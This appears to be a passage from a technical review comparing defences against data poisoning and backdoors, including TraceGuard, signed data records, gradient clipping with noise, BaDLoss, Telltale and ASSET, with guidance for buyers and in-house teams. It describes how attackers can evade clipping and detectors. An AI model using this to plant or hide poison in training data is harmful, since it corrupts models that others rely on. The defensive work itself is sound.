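TraceGuard, the filter for image-text data by Li and colleagues, needs neither verified samples nor a model trained on the suspect data. It relies on the observation that a few poisoned samples must push the model in a common direction, which tends to leave repeated patterns in the dataset. It uses public pretrained networks to turn each image and text into a vector, then computes six features from these vectors and the texts.

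Two of the features measure "neighbour support". For a given sample, TraceGuard finds the $k$ samples with the most similar images and averages how similar their texts are to the sample's own text:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_i} \langle t_i, t_j\rangle$$

Here $t_i$ is the text vector and $N_i$ is the set of image neighbours. A truck photograph with the caption "a red car" has low support, because similar photographs have captions about trucks. The second feature swaps the roles of image and text. The other four features measure how much similarity drops between image and text neighbours, whether it matters which kind of neighbour one follows first, how often a phrase recurs in the dataset, and how much support rises when that phrase is deleted.

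Any one of these features can be extreme for a clean sample, so TraceGuard converts the features into five rankings and counts how many place a sample near the top. It uses this count to decide which samples to remove and how many. Across 19 experiments, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned samples and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 of the 19, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time against a model trained on the remaining data.

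The method doesn't transfer directly to an ordinary classifier, because the labels contain no phrases to count or delete, but neighbour support does. If identical labels have similarity 1 and different labels have similarity 0, $S_i$ is the share of a sample's nearest neighbours that have the same label as the sample. Deep k-NN, an existing defence, uses almost the same test. It flags a sample when its label differs from the most common label among its neighbours. This test suits feature collisions, where an image labelled "dog" lies among images of birds in the network's representation.

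### Signed records of data origin

Signed records let a buyer check who supplied a sample and whether it has changed since, which none of the inspection methods described so far can do. The supplier computes a hash of every file (a short number that changes if the file does) and signs the list of hashes, labels and contributors with a private key. The buyer recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key.

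Signing data protects against changes made afterward. Datasets such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses, and Han and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of that dataset by buying expired domains. A hash recorded during the original collection would expose a swapped image. It would also fail to match if the site's owner had only resized the image, so a mismatch alone is not evidence of an attack.

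A signature doesn't help if a contributor signs and submits poisoned data, or if an annotator assigns wrong labels before the supplier makes the list. But signatures make it harder to deny who contributed what, which makes the contributor check described earlier more reliable.

### Clipping gradients and adding noise

Robust training avoids the question of which samples are poisoned. One form limits how much any sample can change the weights. The training program computes each sample's gradient $g_i$, shortens it to a maximum length $C$, and adds random noise to the sum:

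$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i \,\min\!\Big(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

Here $m$ is the batch size and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. The procedure, called DP-SGD, comes from privacy research, where it limits what a model can reveal about any one person's data. Hong and colleagues tested it as a defence in 2020. They trained a model on clean data, then continued training with poison added to make the model misclassify one target input.

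Against a single poisoned sample, it worked at a price. The table gives the accuracy cost as a share of the clean model's accuracy.

| Data and model | Attack success without defence | With defence | Relative accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records, logistic regression, clipping | 46.6% | 9.3% | under 10% |
| Clothing images, small network, clipping | – | 1.3% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network, clipping | 50.0% | 21.0% | 48% |
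| CIFAR-10, convolutional network, clipping and noise | 50.0% | 21.2% | 15% |

A loss of 48% would take a network from 70% accuracy to about 36%. The last two rows look odd because adding noise to gradients shouldn't normally improve accuracy. Some of the 48% may come from an unlucky setting or run.

An attacker can overcome clipping by adding more samples. In one run on the shopping records, the poisoned sample's gradient was on average 7.46 times as long as a clean sample's during ordinary retraining, but only 1.14 times as long with clipping and a little noise. In a batch of 100, this lowers the poisoned sample's share of the total gradient length from about 7% to 1.1%. Seven such samples in one batch would restore the original share. Hong and colleagues measured an effect of similar size. As they tightened the clipping limit from 8.0 to 0.1, the average number of poisoned samples an attack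 needed rose from 1.08 to 5.43, but the attacks still succeeded more than 94% of the time.

Strong noise did stop these larger attacks, since it keeps the poisoned gradients from adding up in one direction. Success fell to 7% for logistic regression and to 0% for a small neural network, but the two models lost 75% and 61% of their accuracy. Hong and colleagues explain that the noise stays constant while the gradients shrink during training, so it eventually overwhelms what the model learns from the clean samples. They suggest scaling the noise to the average gradient length of the previous epoch, but didn't test this.

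Their defence tests covered untargeted attacks and attacks on a single input, but not backdoors. Clipping may do little against a backdoor with a simple trigger, because the gradients of the poisoned samples shrink as soon as the network has learned the trigger. Most of the attacks in this report also use far more than five samples.

Since 2020, researchers have proposed many other changes to training, with mixed results. Abad, Krček and colleagues compared several of them on CIFAR-100 in a 2025 review, *SoK* (not the federated-learning benchmark with the same main title). Average attack success rates were 21% to 37% with PDB, depending on the poisoning rate, and 18% to 27% with Trap and Replace. With no poison in the data, average accuracy was 71.6% with PDB and 55.3% with Trap and Replace, compared with 82.4% with BadExpert, a defence applied after training that stopped few attacks. Newer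 methods thus still seem to reduce accuracy. PDB also failed completely on ImageNet.

### BaDLoss against six other defences

Alex and colleagues compared BaDLoss with six defences on data that contained seven attacks at once (six on GTSRB). Each attack had its own target class.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: accuracy | GTSRB: attack success | GTSRB: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
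| None | 81.1% | 91.8% | 89.2% | 97.1% |
| Neural Cleanse | 81.1% | 91.8% | 89.2% | 97.1% |
| Activation clustering | 83.2% | 91.8% | 88.8% | 97.8% |
| Spectral Signatures | 46.4% | 90.8% | 80.8% | 96.6% |
| Frequency analysis | 28.5% | 9.8% | 73.9% | 97.4% |
| Lowest-loss 15% removed | 63.9% | 90.7% | 86.2% | 97.1% |
| Cognitive Distillation | 67.2% | 91.0% | 81.7% | 97.1% |
| BaDLoss | 7.98% | 88.4% | 10.29% | 94.8% |

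Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign every image to a given class, and flags classes for which this change is unusually small. Frequency analysis trains a classifier to recognise artificial triggers by their frequencies. Cognitive Distillation looks for the smallest part of an image that preserves the network's output. The lowest-loss row uses the selection rule of Anti-Backdoor Learning but not its unlearning step, which Alex and colleagues found unstable.

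The averages reported for "other defenses", 64.48% on CIFAR-10 and 84.28% on GTSRB, include the row without a defence. The six defences alone average 61.7% and 83.5%, so the error is small and doesn't change the ranking.

A bigger problem is that BaDLoss removed 40% of the data and Spectral Signatures only 15%. In the tuning test described earlier, BaDLoss still left an average attack success rate of 60% when it rejected 20% of the images. If it had rejected only 15%, it would probably have done worse than Spectral Signatures, which left a success rate of 46%. Alex and colleagues don't report how Spectral Signatures performs when it removes 40%, so part of BaDLoss's lead may come from discarding more data.

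The other defences also ran with default settings, which their developers had chosen for one attack at a time. Alex and colleagues argue that Neural Cleanse fails because a small change looks normal when many classes are attacked. This explanation is plausible for CIFAR-10, where seven of ten classes were targets, but less convincing for GTSRB, where only six of 43 were.

With one attack at a time, the ranking of the defenses depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, BaDLoss left an average attack success rate of 4.0% and Spectral Signatures 21.7%, but BaDLoss lost about six more points of accuracy. On GTSRB, Neural Cleanse left 9.7% and BaDLoss 32.7%, and the Neural Cleanse models were also more accurate.

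### Telltale against ASSET and Confusion Training

Gao and colleagues compared Telltale with ASSET and Confusion Training on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the detection rate and the false positive rate.

| Data | ASSET | Confusion Training | Telltale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus, 0.05% poisoned | 90.7% / 1.5% | 12.0% / 8.3% | 96.0% / 0.6% |
| Partial backdoor, 2% poisoned | 73.4% / 37.5% | 96.8% / 2.4% | 97.6% / 0.5% |
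| No poison | – / 37.0% | – / 6.6% | – / 1.2% |

Confusion Training flagged Narcissus samples barely more often than clean ones. Gao and colleagues describe the Narcissus trigger as a meaningful feature of the target class rather than an arbitrary pattern. If so, Confusion Training's random labels may erase the trigger along with the class's ordinary features.

ASSET flagged almost the same share of clean samples in the partial-backdoor test as in the test without poison. It assumes the data are poisoned, and it seems to divide them whether or not it has found a real difference. Its detection rate of 73% is about twice its false positive rate, so its ranking is somewhat informative, but removing the flagged samples would discard more than a third of the clean data.

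Gao and colleagues note that earlier publications also found that ASSET succeeds and Confusion Training fails on Narcissus, and that Confusion Training succeeds on partial backdoors. They cite no earlier publication that confirms ASSET's failures, and ASSET's developers might have found better settings. Telltale detects partial backdoors better than Confusion Training by less than one point, a difference that could easily be chance.

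### How researchers evaluate backdoor defences

Both comparisons come from the developers of the winning method. Abad and colleagues examined 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025 and found that such tests are often narrow. About 73% of the defences were tested on the small datasets MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% of the papers used full ImageNet. Only about 5% reported running time, and most did not discuss what happens when the data contain no poison. About 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. (The introduction to the review describes such tests as almost absent, which doesn't fit that count.)

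By these standards, Telltale's evaluation is unusually broad, since it includes ImageNet, sound, text and clean data. BaDLoss's is narrower, although testing several attacks at once is an improvement. Neither paper reports how much its results vary between runs. This matters because when Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times, attack success fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences.

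They also ran over 3,000 experiments of their own with 15 defences, using the default settings. Results on one dataset were a poor guide to results on another. Metasift, which sifts the data before training, was the only defence that worked on ImageNet, with attack success of at most 1% and accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with Metasift was only about 12%, even without an attack.

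Spectral Signatures did badly in these tests. On CIFAR-100, attacks succeeded 41% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and 95% of the time at 20%. The test is partly unfair, because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. With one target class and wrong labels, a poisoning rate of 0.5% means a class share of 33%, and 5% means 83%. When the class share is above one half, the formula at the start of this section predicts that Spectral Signatures removes clean samples first. The class share can't explain all of the rise in attack success, because attacks also become stronger with more poison, and two other weak defences showed a similar rise.

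The review's experiments did not include BaDLoss, Telltale, ASSET or Confusion Training, so they don't show whether BaDLoss or Telltale is better than the alternatives. The results are still good reason to distrust differences of a few points and to test a method on one's own data before relying on it.

### The methods side by side

The figures in this table come from different experiments, so they indicate rough sizes and shouldn't be used to rank the methods. "Attacks covered" lists attacks against which a method did well in at least one test.

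| Method | Access needed | Clean data needed | Attacks covered | False positives | Accuracy cost | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaDLoss | losses during training | 250 probes | most backdoors, several at once | 35–40% | 3–7 points on CIFAR-10 | 30% of a run, then retraining |
| Telltale | losses of a full run | validation set | universal, partial and clean-label backdoors | mostly under 1%; 1.2% on clean data | probably small | full run and a small encoder, then retraining |
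| Spectral Signatures | trained network, poisoning rate | none | some universal backdoors | up to the fixed share removed, such as 15% | about 1 point | full run, then retraining |
| Activation clustering | trained network | none | some universal backdoors | up to half of the target class | little in the tests above | full run, then retraining |
| Confusion Training | control of training | small set | universal and partial backdoors | 2–8% | depends on samples removed | extra training, then the final run |
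| ASSET | control of training | small set | universal backdoors, Narcissus | 1.5% to 37% | probably large if it removes 37% | extra training, then the final run |
| SAGE | the samples | a few verified clean and poisoned ones | clean-label attacks | about 1% or less on single-input attacks | probably small | one reusable feature extractor |
| TraceGuard | images and texts | none | image-text poisoning | 5% on average; up to 20% on clean data | varies | pretrained networks only |
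| Signed records | supplier's signatures | none | changes after signing | files changed for innocent reasons | none | negligible |
| Clipping and noise | control of training | none | one target input, very few poisoned samples | flags nothing | 4–48% of accuracy, more with strong noise | a gradient for every sample |

Attackers who know which detector a defender uses can weaken the difference the detector relies on, so a published detection rate is best read as an upper limit.

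### A bought dataset

A buyer usually has no earlier runs, so it can't compare class curves with past ones. It also can't assume that any part of the data is clean, which makes BaDLoss, Confusion Training and ASSET risky. Before doing anything else, the buyer should demand and check signed records that name each sample's contributor.

The next step is to train one throwaway network to convergence and log all losses. Telltale can use the losses and activation clustering can use the trained network, so adding the second method takes little extra computation. The buyer should first inspect samples that both methods flag, then those that only one flags, because the methods miss different attacks. For captioned images, TraceGuard can replace the training run.

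The contributor records then show whether most of the flagged samples come from one source. If inspection confirms even a handful of poisoned images, SAGE can search for more of the same kind. Clipping is a poor substitute for these checks because a seller can easily include more than a few poisoned samples.

### An in-house training run

A team that trains its own models usually has earlier runs, older data it trusts, and full control of the training program. It should log every sample's loss in every run and compare each class with its own history, which takes almost no extra computation. If the run continues past convergence anyway, Telltale adds only the computation for its small encoder.

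When one of these raises an alarm, Confusion Training is a sensible second check, because the older data can serve as its clean set and it handles partial backdoors. It can't rule out Narcissus-like attacks. ASSET could help find those, but only by ranking examples for inspection, because it flags so much clean data. Neither method needs to run every time.

Robust training makes less sense as a default here because it lowers the accuracy of every model, and most datasets probably contain no targeted poison. Clipping may be worth trying when the team briefly fine-tunes a trusted model on a small amount of outside data. In that setting, on the shopping records, it reduced the success rate of single-sample attacks from 47% to 18%, but attacks with several samples still succeeded 62% of the time.

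### A model with one safety-critical class

If a model must not mistake pedestrians for anything else, the defender can concentrate on that one source class and accept many more false flags. The defender first needs a test set of pedestrian images whose labels trusted people have checked. If the model makes no mistakes on 300 of these images, its true error rate on similar images is below 1%, at 95% confidence. This test detects label flips but not triggers.

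Relabelled pedestrians would be in the other classes, so the defender should search those classes for samples that the network assigns a high probability of "pedestrian" at any point in training, and a person should inspect all of them. At ten seconds each, 5,000 images take about 14 hours, which is practical for one critical class. Human inspection is good at catching wrong labels but misses most clean-label poison, so the defender also needs Telltale to detect backdoors and influence scores to investigate any pedestrian that the model unexpectedly misclassifies.

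For this model, losing a few points of overall accuracy may be acceptable in order to remove more suspect images, provided that accuracy on pedestrians doesn't fall. At its usual removal rate of 40%, BaDLoss could remove the rare pedestrian images that matter most, such as those taken at night or showing people in wheelchairs, because a network learns unusual images differently from typical ones. The defender should therefore have a person review suspect images labeled "pedestrian" instead of removing them automatically.
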